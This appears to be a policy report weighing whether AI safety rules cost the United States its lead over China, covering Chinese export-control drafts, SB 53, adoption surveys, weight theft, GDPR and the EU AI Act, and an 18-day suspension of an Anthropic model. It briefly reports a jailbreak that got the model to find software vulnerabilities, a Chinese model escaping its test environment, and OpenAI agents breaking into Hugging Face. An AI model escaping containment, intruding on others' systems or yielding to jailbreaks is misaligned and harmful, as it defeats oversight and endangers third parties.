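These would be binding rules about dangerous capabilities, but they concern exports, so they wouldn't stop a Chinese company from building such a system and using it at home. The same draft bans exporting methods for making pathogens more dangerous, but that entry covers laboratory techniques, not AI models.

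For large models in general, the developer would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology if the model met any one of three tests:

- Its training used at least 10^26 computational operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) compares these tests with existing models. The compute threshold is the same as SB 53's, and no Chinese model released by 20 October was thought to have reached it. The largest had used about a fifth as much compute, so a Chinese copy of California's law would not have applied to any of them. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceed two trillion parameters, and several other companies' next models probably will too. The top-ten test is the vaguest because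 the draft doesn't say whose rankings count. Read literally, it could require a licence for a model because it ranked highly for safety.

A separate entry covers models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that a developer could need a licence to send such a model abroad even if the data itself never left China. One exception applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data and the developer meets other conditions, such as ensuring that the model doesn't reproduce the important data.

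How a foreign customer gets a restricted model would matter as much as which model it is:

| Route | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Using the model through an app or over the internet | No control |
| Running a lightweight version on a phone or similar device | No control |
| Using technology that is already public | No control |
| Publishing the weights of a new model | Simpler procedures, possibly an automatic licence |
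| Running the model in the Chinese company's own data centre abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Running it on another company's servers abroad | Licence |

In July, Schaefer guessed that Beijing would let foreigners use new models online immediately but hold back the weights until officials had checked them. The draft comes close to that. Its effect on openness depends on how readily officials grant the licences that are supposed to be automatic.

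The export limits are still a proposal. The consultation closed on 15 November, and *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer dated 3 December, still treats the list as a draft. But a registration requirement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the ministry before exporting any technology on the list, including exports already under way. Registering is not the same as getting permission, and ChinaTalk thinks the aim is to collect information before deciding what to license.

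Companies already seem to be adjusting. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities since the draft appeared, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. Not all of this is a response to the draft. Z.ai carried out security reviews before publishing GLM-5.3's weights in August, two months before the draft, and a company can have commercial reasons for keeping a model closed. According to ChinaTalk, developers also have an incentive to publish their largest models before the list becomes final.

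If the limits take effect, China will mostly lose users and influence abroad. The limits don't restrict training, so they shouldn't slow model development much unless lost foreign income leaves less money for the next model. Less openness could also make work slightly harder for American developers, who can now study Chinese methods for free. The draft shows that China's government is willing to give up customers for security, as the American government was in June when it ordered the cutoff of foreign users of Anthropic's models.

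### Strict rules and fast progress

Chinese developers need a regulator's approval to launch, and they have still stayed within months of the frontier. This refutes the strongest version of the opposing view, that an industry can't advance quickly if it has to answer to a regulator, but it doesn't show that regulation never slows AI down. It is also fairly good evidence that developers can advance quickly under disclosure laws such as SB 53, which don't require approval.

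But it doesn't show that the rules don't hold Chinese developers back, because nobody can observe how China would have done without them. Suppose filing and censorship delay every Chinese model by three weeks. A developer seven months behind the Americans would then be a little over six months behind without the rules. Both numbers fall within the range of current estimates, so outsiders could easily miss a delay of that size. Chinese officials evidently thought strict rules could hold developers back, since they softened the 2023 draft when they feared falling behind.

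A country that trails the leader in AI may also absorb the cost of regulation more easily, because it spends less on finding out what works. The United States, as the leader, can't count on that advantage.

China's rules differ from many American safety proposals in what they regulate. Its filing system resembles a release delay combined with a content test. A developer can keep training while it prepares its application, so China's experience is very weak evidence about the effects of a compute cap or a training pause. Teaching a model to avoid certain political subjects is also a different task from making sure it can't help someone build a weapon. A company could be good at the first and bad at the second, as Kimi K3's escape from its test environment suggests.

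Opponents of American rules are wrong if they say that Chinese developers are unregulated, but correcting this weakens their argument less than it might seem. The current gap between the two countries already reflects any slowdown caused by existing Chinese rules, so a new American law that slowed American developers could still shorten the American lead, however strict those rules are. To offset that loss, China would have to place new burdens on its own developers. The planned safety standards could do this, although the transition periods and sandboxes that Wang promised are meant to limit those burdens.

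## Can safety rules strengthen the country that adopts them?

A safety law may benefit a country even as it reduces the country's lead in AI. Supporters argue that businesses will use AI sooner if someone has checked it, that better security will keep American models out of foreign hands, and that modest rules now could prevent much harsher ones after an accident. A disclosure law that adds 2 per cent to training costs shortens that lead by only about four and a half days, so even a fairly small benefit could outweigh the loss.

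### Why wide use might matter more than invention

The argument about adoption rests on a view of national power held by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. He argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread a new technology most widely through their economies, even if another country had invented it.

In the ECIPE podcast interview *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers* (2025), Ding gives the example of chemistry between 1870 and 1913. Germany dominated the production of synthetic dyes, and the United States sent its best students to German universities for doctorates. But American schools such as MIT turned chemistry into a practical engineering discipline, and their methods spread to food preservation, petroleum and many other industries. The United States overtook Britain in productivity,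 while Germany never did.

Such gains can take decades. When factories first adopted electricity, they used it to drive machines in groups. The larger benefits came after they gave each machine its own power and rearranged the factory floor, and the whole process took about 40 years. Ding doesn't expect AI to have a huge effect on any country's productivity before 2030. Speaking about Europe's prospects, he suggested that if adoption is a marathon, "prudent regulation" may build trust in AI over the long run, whereas a lack of rules in the United States and China could lead to accidents or a severe loss of trust.

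Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told a Senate committee that China had a "diffusion deficit". He divided the indicators in a widely used innovation index into those that measure inventing and those that measure spreading inventions. China's average world rank was close to that of the United States for inventing (13.8 against 11.9) but well behind for spreading (47.2 against 26.9). China also had 29 universities that met a low baseline for training AI engineers, compared with 159 in the United States.

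Ding concluded that claims that American regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water". Part of his reasoning is out of date, because he believed Chinese language models trailed by years and the gap is now about seven months. His figures on diffusion come from 2021 or earlier. He also told the senators that his argument concerns economic growth and has less bearing on military power, which many opponents of regulation worry about most.

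Ding's theory does not favour regulation by itself. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he lists regulatory obstacles among the reasons China has been slow to put AI to use. If wide adoption decides which country gains most, a safety law helps only if it speeds up adoption.

### What holds businesses back

A safety law could strengthen the country that adopts it by helping buyers who can't judge a model themselves. A language model may perform well in a trial and then make an expensive mistake on a case nobody tested. Suppose a clinic is considering software that would save it $100,000 a year if reliable but cost it $300,000 if not. If the clinic thinks there is a 70 per cent chance the software is reliable, it expects to lose $20,000 on average and won't buy it. If an audit it trusts raises its confidence in the same software to 90 per cent, it expects to gain $60,000.

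The Center for AI Policy argues that mandatory testing before release could raise public trust in AI, lead more businesses to adopt it and so increase economic growth. Doubts about AI are common among businesses that don't use it. When the New York Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, asked them for their reasons in August 2026, more than a third were concerned about privacy, security or confidentiality, and a similar share about accuracy or reliability. Roughly a third lacked staff with the right skills, and cost was the least common reason.

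Trust plays a smaller role in other surveys. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports that euro area firms making little or no use of AI most often blame a lack of skills, ahead of data privacy, ethics and compatibility. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows that businesses in the state with no plans to adopt AI most often said it was "not applicable" to them, and an audit can't do much to change that.

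A rough calculation suggests that assurance might raise AI adoption among American firms by a little under three percentage points. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The calculation assumes that a third of the remaining 82 per cent held back because of doubts about accuracy, as in the New York survey, and that audits would win over one in ten of those. That gain would be worthwhile, but the working paper reported an expected rise of four points within six months anyway.

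The existing safety laws are unlikely to achieve even this much, because they address different risks. SB 53 covers catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological weapons. A clinic manager wants to know whether the software will misread a patient's record, and she can't learn that from a developer's published framework on catastrophic risk. Chinese authorities are developing a benchmark for data leaks and false statements, which is closer to what she needs.

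Rules can also hinder AI adoption. Some small businesses interested in AI told the San Francisco Fed that policy and regulatory limits held them back, along with cost and a lack of time and knowledge. Rules on users, such as those in Colorado's original AI act, seem more likely to have this effect than rules on frontier developers.

### Does assurance change what people buy?

Surveys record what people say about trust, but buyers may behave differently when they see the price. A direct test would compare sales of similar models with and without an independent audit. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

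Some evidence from patents suggests that formal checks inside companies affect which AI models they acknowledge using. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that American researchers mention Chinese open models about as often as Chinese researchers do. American patents, however, often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to legal review, compliance, procurement and disclosure decisions. But researchers at American companies do use Chinese models in their published work, so these checks may affect what companies disclose more than what they use. The checks also concern a model's origin, and a good safety audit might not satisfy them.

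Sellers seem to think that assurances about data attract customers. When the software company Ollama began offering Moonshot's Kimi K3 in August 2026, it advertised that it ran the model in the United States and Europe and kept no customer data, according to 一色 in *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも 米企業のAPI利用で58％*. This assurance required no safety law, and it helped to sell a Chinese model.

The same article describes a case where disclosure made little difference to a company's choice. In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of coding software, launched a model without saying that it was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A developer found out within 24 hours, and one of Cursor's founders admitted the company should have said so. Two months later Cursor released a successor built on the same Chinese model and disclosed this from the start. Cursor priced the successor at about a tenth of the price of Claude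 Opus 4.7. The article doesn't report whether any customers left.

### The pull of cheap Chinese models

Many buyers have moved towards Chinese open-weight models, and price is a major reason. The best records come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send work to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) sent through OpenRouter, tracks the early growth. 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026) shows where things stood in November and includes results from a survey of American companies by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures.

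| What is measured | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter tokens, lowest week in late 2024 (open models only) | 1.2% | *State of AI* |
| OpenRouter tokens, highest weeks of 2025 (open models only) | Nearly 30% | *State of AI* |
| OpenRouter tokens used by American companies, July 2026 | 58% | 一色 |
| OpenRouter tokens, 2 to 8 November 2026 | 55% | 凤凰网 |
| American companies' spending on open models, 2026 | 89% | 凤凰网 |
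| American companies' spending on all models, 2026 | At least 3.6% | Calculated from 凤凰网 |

The last two rows are consistent, because open models receive only 4 per cent of what American companies spend on models, and 89 per cent of 4 per cent is 3.6 per cent. Open models receive so little because they are very cheap. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones, and says that the open models' share has risen to 19 per cent. If that means 19 per cent of tokens, then at those prices they would earn about 4 per cent of the money, which matches their share of spending.

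Chinese models are also popular among people who download models instead of paying for access. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that total downloads of Chinese open models had overtaken those of American ones by August 2025 and were more than 400 million ahead by March 2026. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models made up 60.5 per cent of the open-weight models in research papers that used a single model family.

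A cheaper model can save a company so much money that no audit would persuade it to choose a more expensive one. Lindy, a start-up of 25 people, was spending more on access to AI models than on wages. In June 2026 it switched from Claude to DeepSeek's V4 and cut the cost of running its service by about 95 per cent, according to 凤凰网. Other companies divide work between models. A founder of the delivery company DoorDash said the company gives "lower-level work" to a Kimi model and keeps Anthropic's Fable for the hardest tasks, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI-powered large-language models gain traction among foreign firms*.

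Weak safeguards have not kept American companies away either. In the Menlo survey, 61 per cent of their spending on open models went to Moonshot's Kimi models, although researchers in Britain tested Kimi K3 and concluded that it lacked cybersecurity controls. Many of the buyers surveyed in September may not have known about the test.

These figures are weaker evidence about the clinic, because OpenRouter's customers are unusual. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, based on spending by Ramp's business customers, found that only 5.8 per cent of companies that paid for AI in June 2026 used platforms like OpenRouter. The median company using them spent $248 per employee that month, about 23 times as much as the median company that paid for AI. Such experienced buyers can test models themselves, so they have the least need for outside assurance.

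Some buyers also choose open-weight models because they want assurance. According to Fortune (2026), the attractions of these models include more control for the company using them and more confidence that nobody is using its data to train a competing product. A safety audit of a closed model wouldn't necessarily remove that worry about data.

If Ding is right, the spread of Chinese models is less bad for the United States than it looks. An American company that becomes more productive with DeepSeek adds to American productivity, even though the sale goes to a Chinese company. But a law that raised trust in AI generally could increase sales of Chinese models as well as American ones.

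Most of the increase in AI adoption that comes from reassuring customers doesn't seem to require a safety law. Developers and hosting companies already have a commercial reason to offer assurances about accuracy and data, and they can do so by contract. A law could add a common standard that buyers trust more than a seller's own claims, but it would have to require tests of what buyers worry about.

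### Theft and the lead

The case for security rules is stronger. Unlike distillation, the theft of a model's weights gives a follower the whole model at once. If Chinese developers are seven months behind and someone steals the best American model for them, they would have the same model the next day. A disclosure law would shorten the American lead by four and a half days, about one forty-seventh of the seven months lost to the theft.

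A law that reduced the American lead by this much would therefore protect more of the lead than it used up if it cut the chance of such a theft by a little over two percentage points. That figure is too favourable to the law in one respect. The thief would still need chips to run the stolen model and would have to train the next one with much less compute, so the American lead would grow back. If the theft erased only half of the lead, on average, the law would have to cut the chance by about four points.

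SB 53 requires large developers to describe their cybersecurity practices and how they protect the weights of unreleased models. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls it the strictest existing AI cybersecurity regulation. He points out that the defences that stop a hostile AI from hacking its way out of a data centre also stop Chinese spies from hacking in.

### Does describing security improve it?

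Companies haven't been very open about security when left to themselves. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, one of which was to protect their model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what they had published by the end of 2024. On security they looked for three things:

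- cybersecurity practices for model weights
- a programme to detect threats from insiders
- limits on which staff could reach the weights

The average score for weight security was 17 per cent, against 53 per cent for all the commitments together. Eleven companies scored zero.

The weights may still have been well protected, because Wang and colleagues scored only public statements, and a company may not want to describe its defences to attackers. Several of the 11 also do little or no development of their own models, and another, Meta, had published the weights of its main models. The remaining five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had the most to steal. The overall average implies that they scored a little over 50 per cent, so their public statements left out nearly half of what Wang and colleagues looked for.

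A duty to disclose would fix that gap in publication. It could also improve the defences, because someone at the company has to describe them and may discover that a promised safeguard doesn't exist. Once the company has published the description in its framework, the state can fine it for not doing what it described. From 2028, the auditors that Illinois requires could check whether the company is complying.

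But SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A company can promise little and keep that promise, or promise something so general that nobody could show the company had broken it. A very detailed description of its security would be easier to enforce but more useful to a spy. The best solution would be to give the details to a regulator or auditor in confidence and let them test the company's security by trying to break in. This would cost more and work only if they kept the details secret. Nobody has shown that disclosure alone has prevented a theft, and it would be hard to show, since a company may never learn that someone has copied its weights.

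Even without a law, companies have a strong reason to protect their models, because a competitor that steals one gets an expensive product for free. But the company doesn't bear the whole loss. If China gained a military advantage from a stolen model, the harm would fall on the entire country, and no company would count all of it when setting its security budget. Strict security also slows researchers down, which matters to a company racing its domestic competitors. A law that applied to all of them would remove that disadvantage. These are good reasons for a legal security standard, and SB 53 is only a small step towards one.

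Another safety proposal that Alexander mentions could directly protect the American lead by putting tags on AI chips that let governments track their location and use. Its supporters want it partly to monitor a future international pause, but it would also expose the smuggling that has supplied a large part of China's AI compute. Alexander says chip sellers would rather sell to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore without asking too many questions about where the chips end up, so they are unlikely to add the tags voluntarily.

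### Avoiding a harsher law later

At the June 2025 House hearing, Mark Beall argued that light rules now could spare AI the overregulation that held back nuclear power. Another witness, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, supported this argument. Fox Business quotes him as saying that if an accident or misuse happened without a federal framework in place, extreme overregulation would follow.

Alexander makes the same argument using aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He thinks even a minor AI disaster, such as a faulty AI bringing down a few websites by adding malicious code, could cause a panic. He says safety rules would probably be worth it if they halved the chance of a catastrophe in the near future and added 1 per cent to training costs.

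The result depends on how likely an accident is and how many accidents the rules prevent. The table shows how many days of the American lead the rules would save on average, assuming an accident would lead to restrictions that used up six months of it.

| Chance of an accident without rules | Rules prevent a tenth of accidents | Rules prevent half of accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 days | 1.8 days |
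| 10% | 1.8 days | 9 days |
| 30% | 5.5 days | 27 days |

If the rules cost 2 per cent of training costs, they use up about 4.5 days of the lead, but on balance they protect it in three of the six cases. At Alexander's figure of 1 per cent, they use up a little over two days and protect the lead in the same three cases. The table counts only the effect on the lead, not the harm from the accident itself, and preventing that harm is the main reason to want the rules.

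The nuclear comparison supports Beall's argument less than it first appears. He doesn't name the accident in the remarks that Fox Business quotes, but the usual example is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By then, the federal government had already been licensing reactors for more than 20 years, and utilities had begun cancelling reactors before the accident, partly because of rising costs. Aviation also had a federal regulator long before 2001, and in both industries the existing rules failed to prevent a severe reaction.

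Rohit Krishnan uses aviation security to argue the opposite, that an apparatus built for modest rules makes strict ones easier to add. Thomas Mahnken, who testified alongside Beall and Clark, worried that the country could overregulate even without an accident, by "taking counsel of our fears". An existing regulator might respond to an accident more calmly because it understands the industry, or more harshly because it already has the staff and legal powers. The two historical cases better support the possibility of a harsher response, though they can't show what would have happened without a regulator.

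American politicians have so far reacted to AI accidents more mildly than Clark and Alexander feared. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which was far more serious than a few websites going down. Two months later, the Speaker of the House ruled out a moratorium and the president complained about the campaign against AI. An accident that killed people might have a very different effect.

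### Do light rules prevent accidents?

The Hugging Face break-in is also discouraging evidence about whether safety laws prevent accidents. SB 53 had been in force for six months, but it neither stopped the attack nor required OpenAI to report it. The law may have prevented other accidents, but the gap in its reporting requirement matters because incident reports make accidents less likely mainly by letting other companies learn from a mistake before they repeat it. To do that, a law has to require reports of near misses as well as disasters.

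Testing should help more directly, since a company that finds a dangerous ability can add safeguards before release. But large developers were already doing much of this testing before the laws required it, so the laws add only the tests that a company would otherwise have skipped. Nobody has measured how much those extra tests lower the chance of an accident, and Alexander's figure of a half is an assumption.

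Even so, companies can't easily prevent an overreaction on their own. A developer that causes a disaster may bring strict rules on the entire industry, including careful competitors, so it doesn't bear all the consequences of its own carelessness. Voluntary commitments leave the least careful companies free to do little, while a law can set a minimum for everyone it covers. Wang and colleagues scored companies on all eight White House commitments, and the results ranged from 83 per cent for OpenAI to 13 per cent for Apple, although these scores too measured only what companies had published.

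A state law offers less protection against attacks that use a foreign open-weight model, because an attacker can download the model and remove its safeguards. Such an attack could frighten American voters as much as one that used an American model, and Congress might respond with rules that mostly affect American developers.

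## What happened when one country restricted its own industry?

The state safety laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on foreign rivals. The closest evidence comes from older rules on pollution, labour and personal data, and from several interruptions to AI development in 2026.

### Environmental and labour standards

Economists have studied a similar fear about environmental regulation for decades. The pollution-haven hypothesis holds that strict rules raise the cost of producing goods such as steel and chemicals, so production moves to countries with laxer rules. By contrast, Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995) that well-designed rules push companies to find waste they had overlooked and to invent better processes. The weak form of this idea, known as the Porter hypothesis,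 holds only that rules spur innovation, while the strong form adds that the innovation more than pays for the cost of complying.

Pollution havens exist, but their effect on trade is usually small. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), Levinson and Taylor studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the average industry, though, those costs explained only about a tenth of the growth in trade.

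*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017), a review of the research, found that strict rules can reduce trade, jobs and productivity in the short run, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These losses are small compared with other influences on where companies produce, such as transport costs, wages and closeness to customers.

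Evidence also supports the weak form of the Porter hypothesis fairly well. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) compares companies covered by the European Union's carbon market with similar companies outside it. It estimates that the market raised the covered companies' low-carbon patenting by as much as 10 per cent without reducing their other patenting.

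There is much less support for the strong form, the claim that regulation prompts enough innovation to cover the regulated companies' costs. Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012) found in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* that stricter air-quality rules lowered productivity by about 2.6 per cent at the polluting plants that survived. Dechezleprêtre and Sato likewise conclude that the innovation doesn't usually cover those costs.

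Research on labour standards has found even less sign of a penalty. The OECD's *Trade, Employment and Labour Standards* (1996) found no evidence that countries with low standards export more successfully than countries with high ones. Kucera's *Core Labour Standards and Foreign Direct Investment* (2002) found no solid evidence that foreign investors prefer countries with weaker workers' rights. Countries with strong rights also tend to have stable governments and skilled workers, which attract investors, so these comparisons could hide a small penalty.

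An emissions limit raises the cost of every tonne a factory produces, and a foreign factory can often supply an identical tonne. A disclosure law such as SB 53 costs a frontier developer roughly the same however many customers it serves. The industries that lost the most ground under environmental rules are therefore a better guide to the effects of a cap on compute than to those of SB 53. The environmental studies also measure gradual shifts in trade, so they can't show whether losing a few months in AI would matter permanently, as people who fear losing the race believe.

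### Europe's data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. The law covers any company that serves people in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. A foreign rival could therefore gain from it only by doing better outside Europe or by complying more easily.

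*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It attributes the exit of about a third of available apps to GDPR, and finds that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using a model of the app market, it estimates that the law would eventually reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

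The fall in new apps is more worrying than the exits. Many apps have hardly any users, so a store can lose a third of its apps without customers noticing much. But developers can't tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so when half as many appear, some of the missing ones would have been popular. The size of the effect is open to dispute because the law reached apps from all over the world, leaving few unaffected apps for comparison, and because Google also tightened its technical requirements for apps in 2018.

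Investment fell too, at least relative to the United States. In a 2018 working paper, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared the change in European venture deals with the change in American ones over the same weeks. Relative to the American trend, the EU had 17.6 per cent fewer deals a week after GDPR took effect, and the average deal was 39.6 per cent smaller. This method removes influences that affected both places equally, but a fall in Europe and a boom in America could produce the same result. It also counts the same money twice if some investors moved it from European start-ups to American ones, as a European loss and an American gain. The study covered only the first few months, when investors were least sure how regulators would apply the law.

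A later study, *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), used records from a cloud-computing provider to compare European companies with similar American ones. Two years after the law took effect, the European companies stored 26 per cent less data and used 15 per cent less computing than the comparison implied they would have without it.

The law also seems to have strengthened some large American companies. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used, such as advertising and analytics services, by 15 per cent in the short run. The market for these suppliers became 17 per cent more concentrated as Google and Facebook gained share. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2022) estimated that the law cut profits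 by 8 per cent at the companies exposed to it, but that large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

Europe's experience with the GDPR is evidence that regulation can set back a domestic industry and help foreign companies. But the GDPR applies to millions of organisations, many of them small, and limits their use of data, one of the main inputs to their products. That makes it more like Colorado's original AI act, or a restriction on inputs such as data or compute, than like the state laws on frontier developers, which don't restrict either input and place their heavier duties only on the largest companies.

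### The EU AI Act

Opponents of American rules often cite Europe's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on a few uses of AI took effect in February 2025. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had duties on documentation and copyright, and those with the most powerful models must also test them for safety. The heaviest duties cover "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets credit.

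Several well-known AI products did reach Europe late, but the companies and regulators involved mostly pointed to other laws.

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | GDPR |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Digital Markets Act |

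Ireland's data-protection regulator said in June 2023 that Google had not given it enough information about Bard's effect on privacy. A year later it asked Meta to stop plans to train models on Europeans' public posts. Apple blamed its delay in releasing Apple Intelligence in the EU on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products. EU customers could use Apple Intelligence in American English on a Mac months before they could use it on an iPhone. The EU had applied the competition law's platform rules to the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, while the AI Act doesn't distinguish between the two devices.

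All three products arrived in Europe before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, so these cases are poor evidence about the burden of safety testing. The Act may still have made companies cautious in advance, and a developer has more to check under three overlapping laws than under one.

Italy's data regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. It applied the data rules to a Chinese competitor too, ordering DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) measured the effect of the ChatGPT block by comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time,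 so many people had probably regained access to ChatGPT.

The high-risk duties, which business opposed most strongly, have not yet applied to anyone. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay, and the technical standards explaining how to comply were behind schedule. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay shows that European politicians took the complaints seriously, but nobody can measure what these duties cost until companies have to comply.

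Europe was also far behind before the Act existed. Mario Draghi's report for the European Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), put the EU's share of the world's venture capital at 5 per cent, against 52 per cent for the United States and 40 per cent for China. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, China had 15 per cent, and the rest of the world had about a tenth. Even with no safety duties, a European start-up would struggle to pay for a frontier model or find the chips to train it.

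Regulation may have contributed to these shortages. Draghi counts around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and he thinks they discourage young companies from growing. The GDPR studies make this plausible for venture capital. But Draghi also blames fragmented capital markets, expensive energy and national borders that make it hard to sell across the continent. Britain left the EU before the AI Act and has no equivalent, but avoiding the Act has not been enough to close its gap with the United States in private AI investment. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put that investment at $4.5 billion in Britain and $109.1 billion in the United States in 2024.

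### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The closest recent case of a government cutting off a frontier model from its own country began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released a new model in two versions. The public could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while a small group of partners received Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about this.

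Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. It was an "is informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, as described earlier, but its older models stayed available.

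The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, which made the model slightly less useful. The same post reports that every vulnerability in the Amazon report was within reach of weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran that test itself and had an interest in the result. If the result is right, the suspension withheld very little from attackers, who could have used the Chinese model instead.

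The cut-off gave Chinese companies an obvious opening. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reported that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.2 the next day, and that its founder called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" while promoting his own model's openness. Z.ai can't have developed the model in a day, so the suspension improved the timing of the launch rather than the model itself.

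The most detailed figures on what users did come from *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post that tracked the text sent to models through OpenRouter, the marketplace discussed earlier. The table gives each developer's share of that traffic. The last row sums the post's figures for the five Chinese developers it lists.

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
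| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Five Chinese developers together | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

The post's own numbers make it doubtful that Z.ai took most of the share Anthropic lost, as the post concludes. From the week before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic lost 1.5 percentage points, while Google, which had no model suspended, lost 3.2. DeepSeek lost 6.8, so much of Z.ai's gain may have come from another Chinese company. The five Chinese developers' combined share hardly changed. About 5 per cent of the last week's traffic is missing from the table, but even if all of it went to other Chinese models, the total Chinese share rose by only about four points.

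Anthropic's traffic also grew in absolute terms, from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens in the first week of June (19.1 per cent of about 24 trillion) to 5.6 trillion in the last full week of the suspension. The post reports a fall because its comparison starts from the week of Fable 5's launch.

Z.ai's rise also looks smaller once its previous model, GLM-5.1, is counted. The zeros in Z.ai's row seem to leave out that model, which handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2 per cent of the total, according to the post's daily figures. A popular new Chinese model can also win users without American restrictions. Figures from RAND, a research organisation, which the post quotes from Reuters, show that Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3 to 13 per cent in the two months after DeepSeek released R1, when no American model had been suspended.

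The wider move towards Chinese models had also started months earlier. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC figures, reported that American companies using OpenRouter had sent more than 30 per cent of their tokens to Chinese models each week since 8 February. An analyst at OpenRouter pointed to the price, which was 60 to 90 per cent below that of the leading American models.

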